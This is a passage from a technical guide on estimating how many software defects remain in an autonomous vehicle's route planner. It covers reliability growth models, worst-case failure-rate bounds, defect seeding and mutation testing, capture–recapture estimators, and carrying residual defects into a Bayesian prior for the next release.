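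Finkelstein, Tucker and Veeh prove a matching result in *Confidence Intervals for N in the Exponential Order Statistics Problem*. A test of fixed length T that finds R defects gives no finite estimate if the discovery times add up to T(R + 1)/2 or more. For release 1, this happens if the average discovery time is at least 504 hours, just past the middle of the test. If the average were below 200 hours, the estimate would be exactly 120, with no defects left. The model with a = 150 and b = 0.0016 predicts an average of 372 hours, which gives an estimate close to 150.

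The estimate can be infinite even when the model is correct. With 150 equal defects, the team would have found about 49 after 250 hours, and the chance of an infinite estimate would be about one in seven. By 1,000 hours that chance would be negligible, but the likelihood would still be fairly flat. If the average discovery time were 372 hours, totals of 135 and 170 would each have nearly half the likelihood of the best estimate, so the record would give similar support to 15 remaining defects and to 50.

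Estimates from real records have been more erratic. Littlewood and Sofer refitted the model after every failure in data that John Musa of Bell Labs had published. For System 3, the estimated totals after failures 11 to 14 were 55, infinity, 22 and 15. For System 40, the estimate was still infinite after the 53rd failure. The program then ran for 83 hours without failing, and the estimate fell to 78. From the 76th failure to the 99th, the estimate always equalled the number of defects already found, which implied that none remained, but each time the program failed again.

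Forman and Singpurwalla (1977), in *An Empirical Stopping Rule for Debugging and Testing Computer Software*, proposed a rule for deciding when to stop testing. According to Littlewood and Sofer, Forman and Singpurwalla also showed that estimates of N can be trusted only near the end of debugging, with almost all the defects removed. But a team can't tell from the estimate when it has reached that point. From the 25th failure onwards, System 3's estimates matched the number of defects found so far, yet at least 13 more failures followed.

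Littlewood and Sofer explain the instability with a graph of failure rate against number of repairs. In Jelinski–Moranda this graph is a straight line that reaches zero at roughly N repairs. The data all come from the earlier part of the line, so a small error in its slope shifts the estimate of N a long way. The initial failure rate, at the other end of the line, is much easier to estimate.

They also suggest why the model is usually too optimistic. If early repairs remove the defects that cause failures most often, the true graph is a curve that flattens out, so a straight line fitted to it reaches zero too soon.

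In a Bayesian version of the model, Littlewood and Sofer gave the initial failure rate and φ flat priors and calculated a distribution for the number of defects left. This version predicted failures better than maximum likelihood in every data set they analysed, but it still tended to be optimistic. After System 40's 80th failure, it gave a 94% probability that no defects remained. The next failure came 52 hours later, and another 20 followed. Littlewood and Sofer suspected that some entries in that record reflected failed repairs, so it is a severe test. Even so, a posterior distribution can be badly overconfident if the model treats all defects as equal.

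Failed repairs also bias the count directly. Gokhale, Lyu and Trivedi (2006), in *Incorporating Fault Debugging Activities Into Software Reliability Models*, warn that models that assume instant, perfect repair tend to underestimate residual defects. If one in ten of the planner's repairs failed, 12 of the 120 discovered defects would remain in addition to the 30 undiscovered ones. Soyer describes an extension of Jelinski–Moranda in which each repair works with probability q, so the failure rate becomes φ[N − q(i − 1)]. The team would need its own repair records to choose q, because the discovery times provide little information about it.

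The time scale can mislead too. Shape of Code's *deep dive looking for good enough reliability models* (2025) criticises papers in this field for rarely discussing code coverage or how well tests match customer use. If the planner's testers spent 600 hours in a city and then 400 on quiet motorways, discoveries would probably slow down even if no one had repaired anything. The slowdown would lead a growth model to estimate that few defects remained.

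### Entering the result in the network

A team that uses Goel–Okumoto should carry its uncertainty about a and b into the network. One rough way is to vary the average discovery time. For release 1 this average is 372 hours, and it would typically vary by chance by about 25 hours in either direction. The table shows the model fitted to five values of the average, from 322 to 422 hours. The probabilities come from a normal distribution, on the assumption that the team had no strong opinion about a and b beforehand.

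| Probability | Average discovery time | Share of defects found | Expected number left | Failure rate per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 322 hours | 90% | 13 | 0.030 |
| 24% | 347 hours | 86% | 20 | 0.039 |
| 38% | 372 hours | 80% | 30 | 0.048 |
| 24% | 397 hours | 72% | 47 | 0.060 |
| 7% | 422 hours | 62% | 75 | 0.072 |

In the network, this becomes a node with five states, one for each row. An arrow runs from it to the number of residual defects, which, for each state, has a Poisson distribution with the mean given in the corresponding row. The resulting distribution has a mean of 34 and a standard deviation of 17, compared with 30 and 5.5 when a and b are known exactly. The probability that more than 50 defects remain rises from about 1 in 3,000 to about 1 in 7.

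The same node should also determine the failure rate per defect. When many defects remain, each one must rarely cause failures, or testing would have found more of them. If the two quantities were independent, the network could combine 75 defects with the rate per defect from the top row, giving 0.17 failures per hour, more than twice the highest rate in the table.

All five rows assume that defects have equal rates, so the builder should add a node for the choice of model. Suppose the team gives Littlewood's model, which estimates that 120 defects are left, a 30% probability. The expected number left then rises from 34 to about 60. The 30% is a judgement, and the discovery times will barely change it, but leaving out the node would give Goel–Okumoto a probability of 100%.

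The builder must also avoid counting the same evidence twice. The table already uses the 120 discoveries, so if the network has a node for defects found in release 1, entering 120 there as well would make the result look more certain than it is. The builder can instead enter the count at that node and use the discovery times only to estimate the detection probability.

### A limit that doesn't need the discovery times

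Bloomfield and Guerra's barrier model used a count of N defects to calculate an upper limit of N/(et) on the expected failure rate after t hours. The limit comes from Bishop and Bloomfield's *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* and requires only the initial number of defects and the hours of use.

After t hours of testing, a defect with failure rate r contributes an expected r·exp(−rt) to the remaining failure rate. This contribution is largest at r = 1/t, where its derivative, (1 − rt)exp(−rt), is zero. After 1,000 hours, a defect with a rate of 0.01 per hour contributes almost nothing, because testing has almost certainly exposed it. A defect with a rate of 0.0001 has probably survived but contributes only 0.00009 per hour. The largest contribution, 0.00037 per hour, comes from a defect with a rate of 0.001.

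For release 1, the limit is 150/(2.718 × 1,000), or about 0.055 per hour. The Goel–Okumoto estimate of 0.048 is close to the limit because the model gives every defect a rate of 0.0016, near the worst case of 0.001.

N must be the number of defects at the start of the t hours. Using the 30 that remain at the end would give a limit of 0.011 per hour, less than a quarter of the Goel–Okumoto estimate. The limit averages over defects that testing might or might not have exposed, so it doesn't hold for defects selected because they survived.

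Bishop and Bloomfield assume that the operational profile is constant, that each defect is perfectly repaired after its first failure, and that repairing one defect doesn't change the failure rates of the others. Their later paper, *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (2002), adds the assumption that no two defects cause failures on the same inputs, so that their failure rates can be summed.

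The later paper also stresses that the limit applies to the expected failure rate. If all 150 defects had the worst-case rate, about 55 would be expected to survive the test, but 61 could easily survive by chance, giving a failure rate of 0.061 per hour. Uncertainty about N is easier to handle, because the mean of its distribution can be used directly in the formula.

The limit is too low if N is too low. If Littlewood's model with 240 defects is right, the true failure rate is 0.060 per hour, which is above the limit calculated from 150 defects. The correct limit would be 240/(et), or 0.088 per hour. A team that takes N from a Goel–Okumoto fit therefore carries that model's optimistic bias into a calculation that looks conservative. An estimate based on the program's size or development process would at least be independent of the discovery times.

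Even with the right N, the limit can be too pessimistic, by an amount that depends on how widely the defects' rates vary. Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that it is at most 4.2 times too high when the rates are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over five orders of magnitude. In another paper, *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, they obtain a less pessimistic limit by assuming that the logarithms of the rates follow a normal distribution.

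They compared the original limit with several real records. In an experiment with three versions of one program, with 31 known defects between them, most times to failure were longer than the limit. The one that fell far short came from a defect that a repair had introduced. For a telephone exchange, the average time between failures was sometimes more than ten times the limit, but it dropped after heavy use, apparently because new sites used the software differently. These results are encouraging, but they depend on setting N from the defects eventually found, which a team deciding whether to release doesn't yet know.

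Some broken assumptions are easy to correct for. If a defect must cause d failures before engineers diagnose and repair it, the limit becomes Nd/(et). With three failures per repair, release 1's limit would rise to 0.17 per hour. A repair at time s that introduces a new defect adds at most 1/(e(t − s)), which is large just after the repair but shrinks with further use.

A change in operational profile can undermine the estimate more. Bishop, in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, assumes that each defect sits in one block of code and causes failures in proportion to how often that block runs. In his simple example, a program has a common block and two branches of equal length. Testing takes one branch 99% of the time, but actual use splits evenly between them. The average limit becomes 17 times higher, almost entirely because of the branch that testing neglected.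 If testing had split evenly, the limit would not have changed even with lopsided use. For the planner, this is a reason to spend test hours on manoeuvres that ordinary driving seldom needs, such as unprotected turns.

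## Planting known defects to measure what testing misses

The discovery times from release 1's planner fit a total of 150 defects about as well as 240, because they don't indicate what share of the defects the testing reached. A team can measure that share by planting defects before testing starts and counting how many the testers find. Engineers call this defect seeding, error seeding or bebugging.

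In *The Psychology of Computer Programming*, Gerald Weinberg proposed planting artificial bugs in programs to counter overconfidence, much as SAGE, an American air-defence system, showed its radar operators artificial aircraft to keep them alert. He wanted to train, motivate and evaluate programmers, and did not use the method to count the defects left in a program. Rudner (1977), in *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a report for the US Air Force, credits that suggestion to Harlan Mills, who co-wrote *Cleanroom Software Engineering*.

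### Mills's estimator

Native defects are the ones that developers put in by accident. If testing finds the same share of native defects as of planted ones, then

native defects = native defects found × planted defects / planted defects found.

Suppose the team in the invented program had planted 50 defects in release 1's planner before the 1,000 hours of testing, and the testers had found 40 of them along with the 120 native defects. The estimate would be 120 × 50 / 40 = 150 native defects in total, so 30 would be left.

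This estimator overestimates slightly on average. For programs with more than about 50 defects, Rudner recommends a less biased version that adds one to each count. The testers found 160 defects altogether, so this version gives (160 + 1)(50 + 1)/(40 + 1) − 1, or about 199 defects. Subtracting the 50 planted ones leaves 149.

Chance matters more than this bias, especially with small numbers. In one of Rudner's examples, a program has 100 defects, 20 of them marked, and a tester finds 25. The expected number of marked defects among those 25 is five, which gives the correct estimate of 100 in total. If the tester finds four marked defects, the estimate rises to 125, and if the tester finds six, it falls to 83.

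### A distribution for the detection probability

A Bayesian version shows how uncertain the estimate is. The beta distribution describes an uncertain probability with two numbers, a and b, and has a mean of a/(a + b). A uniform prior, which treats every detection probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, is Beta(1, 1). Each planted defect the testers find adds one to a, and each one they miss adds one to b.

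Finding 40 and missing 10 therefore gives Beta(41, 11). Its mean is 0.79, and the detection probability has a 95% chance of being between about 0.67 and 0.89. Dividing the 120 native defects found by those limits gives totals of 179 and 135, so between 15 and 59 are left.

That range is a little too narrow, because the number of native defects found also varies by chance. If the team thought every total equally likely beforehand, allowing for this variation widens the range to about 13 to 66.

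The distribution can go straight into the network's detection-probability node. If the software needs intervals, the table looks like this:

| Detection probability | Chance | Native defects left if testing found 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 7% | more than 51 |
| 0.70–0.75 | 17% | 40–51 |
| 0.75–0.80 | 32% | 30–40 |
| 0.80–0.85 | 31% | 21–30 |
| Above 0.85 | 13% | fewer than 21 |

A neater way is to add a node for the number of planted defects found, with a binomial distribution for 50 defects and an arrow from the detection probability. Entering 40 at that node updates the detection probability. The builder can then keep the existing evidence about the testers' experience and process, which supplies the prior. If that prior were Beta(10, 10), centred on 0.5, the planted defects would change it to Beta(50, 20), with a mean of 0.71, and about 48 native defects would be left instead of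 30.

The result could also settle which growth model is right, but only if the planted defects were as hard to find as the native ones. According to Littlewood's model of release 1, testing found only half of the planner's defects. If testing also found each planted defect with probability 0.5, the chance of finding exactly 40 out of 50 would be about 1 in 110,000. With a detection probability of 0.8, it would be about 1 in 7. The team's 30% probability for Littlewood's model would then fall almost to zero.

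### When planted defects are easier to find

Suppose testing finds 80% of planted defects but only 60% of native ones. The team would still see 40 planted and 120 native defects, but the planner would have had 200 native defects before testing, so 80 would remain. Planting more defects of the same kind would make the estimate of the 80% rate more precise, but the team needs the 60% rate to calculate how many native defects remain.

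The builder can represent this doubt with a node for the relative ease of finding planted defects. If the team gives a 60% probability to equal difficulty and 40% to the case above, the expected number of defects left is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 80, or 50. The team can't tell from the counts which case is true without other evidence about the number of native defects, such as the planner's size.

Discovery times provide a weak check on whether the planted defects are as easy to find as the native ones. If all native defects were equally easy to find and testing found only 60% of them, about 74 of the 120 native discoveries should come in the first 500 hours, instead of the 83 expected at 80%. In either case, about 28 of the 40 planted discoveries should come in those first 500 hours. A difference of nine native discoveries is less than twice what chance typically produces, so the check would reveal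 only a large mismatch.

Some defects are also harder to find than others. This need not bias the total if the planted defects have the same mix of difficulties as the native ones, but a team that plants mostly simple defects can be badly misled. Rudner therefore considers sorting defects by difficulty. Suppose 40 of the planted defects were simple and 10 subtle, and the testers found 38 of the simple ones and 2 of the subtle ones. If they also found 100 simple and 20 subtle native defects, the separate estimates would be about 105 simple and 100 subtle native defects in total. That leaves about 85 native defects unfound, nearly all of them subtle, compared with 30 under the pooled estimate. The estimate for subtle defects is very uncertain because the testers found only two of the planted ones.

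One defect can also hide another. If a planner always aborts before entering a roundabout, its code for leaving one never runs, so testers can't find defects in that code until someone fixes the abort. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) argues that defects are not interchangeable draws from a fixed pool, because each such repair enlarges the set of defects that testers can discover. A high detection rate on the current build may therefore be weak evidence about code that testing could not yet reach.

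### Do artificial defects resemble real ones?

In 1985, John Knight and Paul Ammann tested the assumptions behind seeding. They took 17 Pascal programs, written independently by different programmers to do the same job, and made 408 versions with one planted defect each. They measured how hard a defect was to find by the average time until the program failed. In *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique*, they conclude that planted and native defects were about equally hard to find overall, which supports Mills's estimator. However, difficulty varied widely within each group, and some planted defects accidentally corrected native ones.

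Most later experiments have used mutants, which are copies of a program with one small mechanical change, such as a deleted statement or a plus sign turned into a minus. Software can make thousands of them. In *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* (2005), Andrews, Briand and Labiche compared mutants with 38 real defects in Space, a program of about 5,900 lines developed at the European Space Agency. They ran 5,000 randomly chosen sets of 100 tests. On average, a set found 75% of the mutants and 77% of the real defects.

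They also tried seven small programs with hand-planted defects, where the average test set found 90–99% of the mutants but only 63–93% of the hand-planted defects. One likely reason is that the people who made those programs had discarded about 38% of the suggested defects for being too easy to find and 18% for being too hard. A team that selected its planted defects in the same way would underestimate its detection probability and so overestimate the number of native defects left. Only Space had real defects, so comparing real with hand-planted defects also means comparing programs of very different sizes.

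Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, used much more data, with 357 real defects from five Java programs and 230,000 mutants. For each real defect, they compared the developers' tests with and without a test that exposed it. For 73% of the defects, the tests caught at least one more mutant when that test was included. Of the other 95 defects, 32 would need stronger or new kinds of mutation, and 63, or about 17% of the total, had no obvious mutation that would resemble them. A team that plants only mutants therefore gets no direct evidence about how well its tests find defects like those 63.

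Just and colleagues also found that test sets that caught more mutants were better at finding real defects. But larger test sets tend to catch more of both. In *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) measured how test set size affected the correlation between catching mutants and finding real defects in C and Java programs. Most correlations were between 0.35 and 0.75 when the size of the test sets varied. When the test sets were the same size, the correlations fell to between about 0.05 and 0.20.

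Because these correlations are weak, a test set that catches 80% of mutants may be no better at finding real defects than one of the same size that catches 75%. Testing may still find the same share of mutants as of real defects on average. Papadakis and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of mutants closely matched the behaviour of the real defect. Even so, the test sets that caught the most mutants found more real defects than randomly chosen ones of the same size, so mutants can help a team improve its tests even if they are a poor measure of what those tests miss.

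Language models can now write more realistic mutants. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents SMART, a system that retrieves similar bugs from a collection of 130,000 real ones and uses them as examples. In an evaluation on 1,991 real Java bugs, the tests that exposed the bug also detected SMART's mutants in 92.6% of cases, compared with 57.9% and 32.0% for two earlier language-model methods.

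The mutants matched the real bugs much less closely when compared by exactly which tests failed. The Ochiai coefficient measures this by dividing the number of tests that fail on both the mutant and the bug by the geometric mean of the numbers that fail on each. It is 100% when the same tests fail on both, and SMART averaged 38%. SMART also had the advantage of making its mutants in the code where each real bug was, which a team looking for unknown defects can't do.

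Some mutants do not change the program's behaviour, so no test can find them. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026), 9 of 65 undetected mutants written by language models left behaviour unchanged, while 49 were serious bugs in unusual cases. If the same proportion of the planner's ten undetected planted defects left behaviour unchanged, excluding them would reduce the estimate of remaining native defects from 30 to 26. A team should therefore inspect every planted defect that its testers miss.

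All the comparisons with real defects are limited to defects that somebody eventually found, and those left in release 1 are probably harder to find. For the planner, roughly equal difficulty is a reasonable possibility to start with, but the network should give substantial probability to native defects being harder to find than planted ones. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) notes that, for neural networks, it remains unclear whether artificial defects even resemble real ones.

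### Using two test teams instead

Instead of planting defects, a team can have two groups test the same build separately. This method is called capture–recapture because ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. Rudner credits M. Hyman with suggesting it as an alternative to seeding.

If the groups find n₁ and n₂ defects, with m in common, the simplest estimate of the total is n₁n₂/m. The reasoning is that the second group should find the same share of the first group's defects as of all defects. Chapman's version, which *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) applies to links in a library of mathematical proofs, reduces the bias:

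N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1.

Suppose two groups test the planner and find 83 defects each, 46 of them in common. Together they found 120 different defects. The simple formula gives an estimated total of 83 × 83 / 46, or about 150, and Chapman's gives about 149.

This removes the worry that planted defects may be unrealistic, but the groups must be independent. If they use the same library of driving scenarios, they will tend to find the same defects, and the estimate of how many remain will be too low. For example, if each group finds 93 defects with 66 in common, they have still found 120 in total, but the estimated number left is only 11.

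The opposite happens if one group tests in simulation and the other on a track, and each method exposes different defects. If each group finds 70 defects and only 20 are the same, the estimate is that 125 remain. Rudner compares this to the groups fishing in different waters.

The estimate is also too low when some defects are harder to find than others, even if the groups never communicate. Suppose a program has 100 easy defects, which each group finds with probability 0.7, and 200 hard ones, which each finds with probability 0.1. Each group will find about 90 defects, and about 51 of these, mostly easy ones, will be found by both. The formula then gives a total of 159. The groups have found 129 between them, so the estimate implies that about 30 are left, when there are actually 171.

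Somebody also has to decide whether two bug reports describe the same defect. If the planner's two groups missed six of their 46 matches, they would count 126 different defects and estimate a total of 172. The estimated number of undetected defects would then rise from 30 to 46.

Researchers have used capture–recapture mostly for inspections of documents and code. Eick and colleagues applied it to 13 reviews of requirements and designs in 1992, but did not know the true number of defects. Briand and colleagues later used four requirements documents, each with 15 to 29 known defects that researchers had put back, so they could check the estimates. Those documents are small compared with a vehicle's planner, and an inspector reading a document may miss different defects from a tester running software.

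### Many testers and Chao's estimator

With more testers, the team can count how many of them found each defect. Many defects with only one finder suggest that many others have none. The statistician Anne Chao's estimator uses this pattern:

total = kinds seen + (kinds seen once)² / (2 × kinds seen twice).

Here each defect is a "kind". If twenty testers find 120 defects, 30 of them found by exactly one tester and 15 by exactly two, the estimated total is 120 + 30²/(2 × 15), or 150. If 60 had been found by exactly one tester and still 15 by exactly two, the estimate would be 240.

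The formula comes from a lower limit. Suppose that the number of times testers find defect i follows a Poisson distribution with mean μᵢ. The expected numbers of defects found zero, one and two times are then

f₀ = Σe^(−μᵢ), f₁ = Σμᵢe^(−μᵢ) and f₂ = ½Σμᵢ²e^(−μᵢ).

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that f₁² is at most f₀ × 2f₂, so f₀ must be at least f₁²/(2f₂). The two are equal when every defect is equally easy to find. When some defects are harder to find than others, testing may have missed more than the formula gives. For a team deciding whether to release, Chao's estimate is therefore a reason to think that at least that many defects exist, but it doesn't rule out more.

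The limit can be wrong if the testers' finds are not independent. If the testers copy one another's scenarios, fewer defects will be found by only one tester and more by several, which makes the estimate too low. If each tester specialises in different situations, more defects will be found by only one tester, which can make the estimate too high.

*Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes four versions of capture–recapture, which differ in whether they assume that defects vary in difficulty and that testers vary in ability. It cites a review in which the three most effective estimators for software were two of Chao's and one based on the jackknife, a technique that corrects bias by recalculating the estimate with parts of the data left out. Each of the three allows for differences between defects or between testers, but not both. Both probably matter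 for a vehicle's planner, so a team could compare several estimators and treat disagreement between them as part of the uncertainty.

### Choosing, planting and removing the defects

The number of defects to plant depends on how precise the estimate needs to be. The table assumes that testing finds 120 native defects and 80% of the planted ones, and that both kinds are equally easy to find. As in the first calculation above, the ranges include only uncertainty about the detection probability.

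| Planted | Found | 95% range for native defects left |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 8–129 |
| 50 | 40 | 15–59 |
| 200 | 160 | 21–42 |

Ten planted defects are clearly too few. Going from 50 to 200 helps, but planting more than 200 adds little. Even if the detection probability were known to be exactly 0.8, chance variation in how many native defects testing finds would leave a range of about 19 to 43 for the number still undetected. The extra effort would be better spent on making the planted defects realistic.

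Rudner gives an example with two test groups and a program thought to have about 150 defects. For the estimate of that total to have a standard error of about 30, each group needs to find around 45 defects, of which about 13 should be the same. The extra time goes mainly to finding those 13 twice. Both groups must test the same unrepaired build, however, so repairs have to wait or go into a separate copy.

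Someone other than the testers should plant the defects, and the testers should not know where they are or how many to expect. The planner's repair history is a good source of defects to plant. Just and colleagues recreated real defects by reversing the code changes that had repaired them, and the invented team could do the same with defects from before release 1. These would be realistic in form, but they may be easier to find than the ones still hidden, because earlier testing found them. Adding some mutants and some deliberately subtle defects would give a wider mixture, and the team should record the results for each type separately.

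The planted defects must be present for the whole period the team wants to assess. If the team added them halfway through the 1,000 hours, testing would find only about 28 of the 50, assuming the same rate of discovery as before, and the team would estimate that 94 native defects were left. Planting only a few defects in each build reduces the risk that they interfere with one another or with native defects, but each build then needs enough testing to be comparable with the rest.

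Removing planted defects also takes care. Simon Fraser University's *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* quotes a warning from SWEBOK, a standard guide to software engineering, about "the obvious risk of leaving them there". A commenter on *Examples and Best Practices for Seeding Defects?*, a 2013 question on a software testing forum, recommends a separate branch that contains only the planted defects. The team can then fix native defects in the main code and build the release from code that never had planted ones. It should still rerun the tests on that build, since a planted defect may have masked a native one.

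A vehicle with planted defects should run only in simulation or on a closed track. The team therefore can't assume that the detection probability it measures there also holds for tests on public roads.

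## Turning release 1's residual defects into a prior for release 2

Release 2's planner contains much of release 1's code, so it starts with some of the same defects. The prior for release 2 has to include them, since leaving out the defects in existing code was what spoiled the first predictions in the Philips trial. For hand-written code, the accounting is

defects in release 2 = inherited defects − those in deleted code + those in new code + those introduced by repairs.

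In the invented program, the team estimated that 30 defects remained in release 1's planner. It then deleted a fifth of the planner's code and wrote 4,000 new lines. If the 30 defects were spread evenly, the rewrite removed 6 of them and left 24. At 15 defects per thousand lines, the new code adds 60. One in twenty of the 120 repairs to release 1 introduced a new defect, which adds 6 more. Release 2's planner therefore goes into testing with 24 + 60 + 6 = 90 defects, and if testing finds 80% of them, 18 remain.

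Every figure in this sum is uncertain, so each should be a node with its own distribution. The number of surviving defects is easy to get wrong because defects are rarely spread evenly. Ostrand, Weyuker and Bell (2005), in *Predicting the location and number of faults in large software systems*, used each file's code and history to predict how many defects it would have in the next release. They tested this on 17 releases of one industrial system and nine of another. The 20% of files with the highest predictions contained 71% to 92% of the defects later detected, and 83% on average. *Replication and Variations of the Prediction Model* extends the work to six systems and describes the accuracy as generally very good.

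If the planner's hidden defects were that concentrated, rewriting the worst fifth of the files would leave only about 5 of the 30, while rewriting the same number of better files would leave about 29. However, these studies located defects that somebody had detected, and hidden ones may be elsewhere, as they were in the system that Fenton and Neil described.

Deleting code doesn't always remove the defect either. If release 1's planner yields to the wrong vehicle at a junction because its specification is wrong, new code written to that specification will make the same mistake.

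### Defects that have already escaped once

The assumption that testing finds 80% of everything is doubtful for the 24 survivors. They are in release 2 because 1,000 hours of testing failed to find them, so they are probably harder to find than an average defect. Suppose that testing finds only 20% of them:

| | Before testing | Share found | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survivors from release 1 | 24 | 20% | 19 |
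| New code and bad repairs | 66 | 80% | 13 |
| Total | 90 | 64% | 32 |

The estimate rises from 18 to 32, and the surviving defects make up about a quarter of the defects before testing and well over half of those left after it.

This selection effect occurs even if the testers don't get any worse. Suppose release 1's planner started with 120 easy defects, which testing finds with probability 0.975, and 30 hard ones, which it finds with probability 0.1. Testing would find 117 easy defects and 3 hard ones, or 80% in total. Of the 30 it missed, 27 would be hard. Repeating the same testing on those 30 would find an average of 2.9 easy defects and 2.7 hard ones, or 19%.

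In general, if detection probabilities have mean m and variance v, the average for defects that have escaped once is

m − v/(1 − m).

With m = 0.8, the average falls to 0.2 if v is 0.12 (a standard deviation of about 0.35). That spread is wide, so 20% is rather pessimistic. If every defect were equally easy to find, v would be zero and testing would find 80% of the survivors too.

The growth models fitted to release 1 also disagree about what share of the survivors further testing would find. Goel–Okumoto gives all defects the same failure rate, so it predicts that another 1,000 hours would find 80% of them, while Littlewood's model predicts a third. Littlewood's model also implies that release 1 had 120 defects left, so 96 would survive the rewrite and release 2 would start with 162. If, as that model suggests, testing then found a third of the survivors and half of the other defects, 97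 would remain. The choice of growth model for release 1 can therefore matter more to release 2 than the selection effect does.

Because of this effect, a network with a single detection probability can underestimate how many defects remain. In the table, testing finds about 58 defects. With a detection probability of 80%, the network would estimate that release 2 had 72 defects and that only 14 are left. The defects that survived release 1 need their own detection probability, as inherited defects have in the NRC's network.

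Planting defects in release 2 will provide that probability only if some of them are as hard to find as the defects that survive testing. The best candidates are copies of defects that release 1's testing missed and that were found later.

The extra defects don't raise the failure rate in proportion, because many of the remaining defects went undetected by rarely causing failures. But if release 2 will often meet situations that release 1's tests seldom reached, a defect that went undetected for 1,000 hours could start causing failures every week.

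### How long defects last in other software

The best evidence about inherited defects comes from security vulnerabilities, because researchers have traced many of them to the release that introduced them. Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, did this for 15 versions of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put unusual effort into security. They collected 140 vulnerabilities reported over seven and a half years, searched old source code for the version where each first appeared, and recorded when somebody reported or repaired it.

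Of the 140 defects, 87 (62%) were already in the first version studied, and half of those took at least 2.6 years to be found. The other 53 entered with later versions, which came out about every six months. The study's table shows that only 8 of these were fixed before the next version came out. The remaining 45 were inherited by at least one later version.

At least 61% of the code in the last version had not changed since the first, and 62% of the vulnerabilities had been there from the start. These similar shares give some support to the assumption that defects survive in proportion to the code that survives. But people had less time to search the newer code, so its share of the vulnerabilities will probably grow.

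The figures for new code give less support for multiplying lines by a fixed rate. One version added 420,000 lines and 14 known vulnerabilities, while another added 2.23 million lines and 4 known vulnerabilities. Ozment and Schechter found no significant correlation between the size of a change and the number of vulnerabilities reported within four years. However, they had only eight versions to compare, and renamed files inflated some of the line counts, so they could easily have missed a real relationship. The estimate of 60 defects in the planner's new code should still have a wide distribution. A rate of 5 defects per thousand lines would give 20, and a rate of 25 would give 100.

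Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and 263 vulnerabilities, and added 1,630 from nine years of Firefox. In both programs, most of the code and most of the vulnerabilities in a release came from the previous release, and the vulnerability density of inherited code generally fell over time. The density in new code fluctuated widely, with no sign that developers were getting better at avoiding vulnerabilities.

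Their method would also help the invented team. They looked at the lines that each repair changed, then used the version-control system to find the release in which somebody had last edited them. When a repair touched lines of different ages, they calculated both the latest and the earliest possible release. The two agreed for only 38% of OpenBSD's vulnerabilities and 44% of Firefox's. One repair deleted 64 lines, 63 dating from release 6.2 and one from release 4.5. An engineer who knows the planner could settle many such cases by reading the code.

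It is less clear how quickly a program runs out of old defects. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, could not rule out that people keep finding vulnerabilities in a program at a constant rate for years. If so, we could learn almost nothing from the record about how many are left. Ozment and Schechter, who had better data on when each vulnerability originated, did find a decline. People reported 58 of OpenBSD's original vulnerabilities in the first half of the study and 28 in the second.

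They also tried seven growth models, and only Musa's logarithmic model passed their tests of fit and prediction. From it they estimated that 67.6% of the original vulnerabilities had been found. That percentage is hard to interpret, because the model sets no finite limit on the total number of vulnerabilities. The model's estimate that the rate of reports fell by about half, from 0.051 to 0.024 per day, is easier to believe.

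These results don't transfer directly to a planner. Nobody recorded how hard people looked for vulnerabilities, so a fall in reports could partly reflect a loss of interest. Vulnerabilities are also a small and unusual share of all defects. But the two studies do establish that defects can survive many releases of heavily used and carefully inspected code, so it is risky to assume that another round of testing will remove the old ones.

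### How much defect counts vary between releases

Tosun Mısırlı's thesis, *Modelling Software Reliability Using Hybrid Bayesian Networks*, covers ordinary defects in 44 consecutive releases of a Turkish telecommunications company's software, which came out every two weeks. The number of defects reported after each release ranged from 12 to 91, with a mean of 47 and a standard deviation of 21. Chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 7. Using an earlier release's count to predict a later one's would typically have given an error of about 30, assuming the releases varied independently. Part of the variation must have come from differences in what each release contained, which is why the accounting for release 2 treats new code separately.

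The thesis uses Bayesian networks to explain this variation. The networks combine nine measurements of development and testing, such as the amount of changed code and the number of test defects, with managers' answers to a questionnaire about specifications and project management. The best network came within 25% of the actual count for 84% of the releases. Without the questionnaire, the same design did so for 48%.

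Those figures describe how well the networks fitted releases whose defect counts were known. Sampling accurately from a posterior doesn't show how well the model would predict a release that wasn't used to fit it, although the thesis argues that separate test data are unnecessary because its sampling method avoids bias. The final equation alone has ten coefficients, which is a lot to estimate from 44 releases. A fairer test would have been to fit the network to the first 30 releases, say, and predict the other 14. On a second company's data, which covered 43 weeks instead of separate releases, each network's estimates were within 25% of the actual value at most 44% of the time, and adding the questionnaire didn't help.

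The networks also have no arrow from one release's residual defects to the next release's. They estimate what the releases have in common, but not how many defects carry over from one to the next.

### Reusing the rate of discovery

A team can also carry over from release 1 the rate at which testing exposes defects. Xie, Hong and Wohlin (1999), in *Software reliability prediction incorporating information from a similar project*, proposed taking this rate from an earlier project. Hu, Dai and colleagues (2006), in *Early software reliability prediction with extended ANN model*, explain that earlier work with Goel–Okumoto-type growth models assumed that two similar projects have the same failure rate. They suggest training a neural network on the earlier project's failure data instead.

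For release 2, the simple version would keep the rate b = 0.0016 per hour from release 1 and estimate only the total number of defects. At that rate, 200 hours of testing should find 27% of them. If testing finds 25, the estimated total is about 91. The team gets this estimate long before it could make one from release 2's data alone.

The selection effect breaks this assumption. If 1,000 hours of testing finds only 20% of the 24 survivors, 200 hours will find about one of them, along with 18 of the 66 new defects (27%). Dividing the 19 defects found by 27% gives a total of about 70, when the true number is 90. The calculation misses nearly all the survivors, so it is better to apply it only to the new defects and add the survivors separately.

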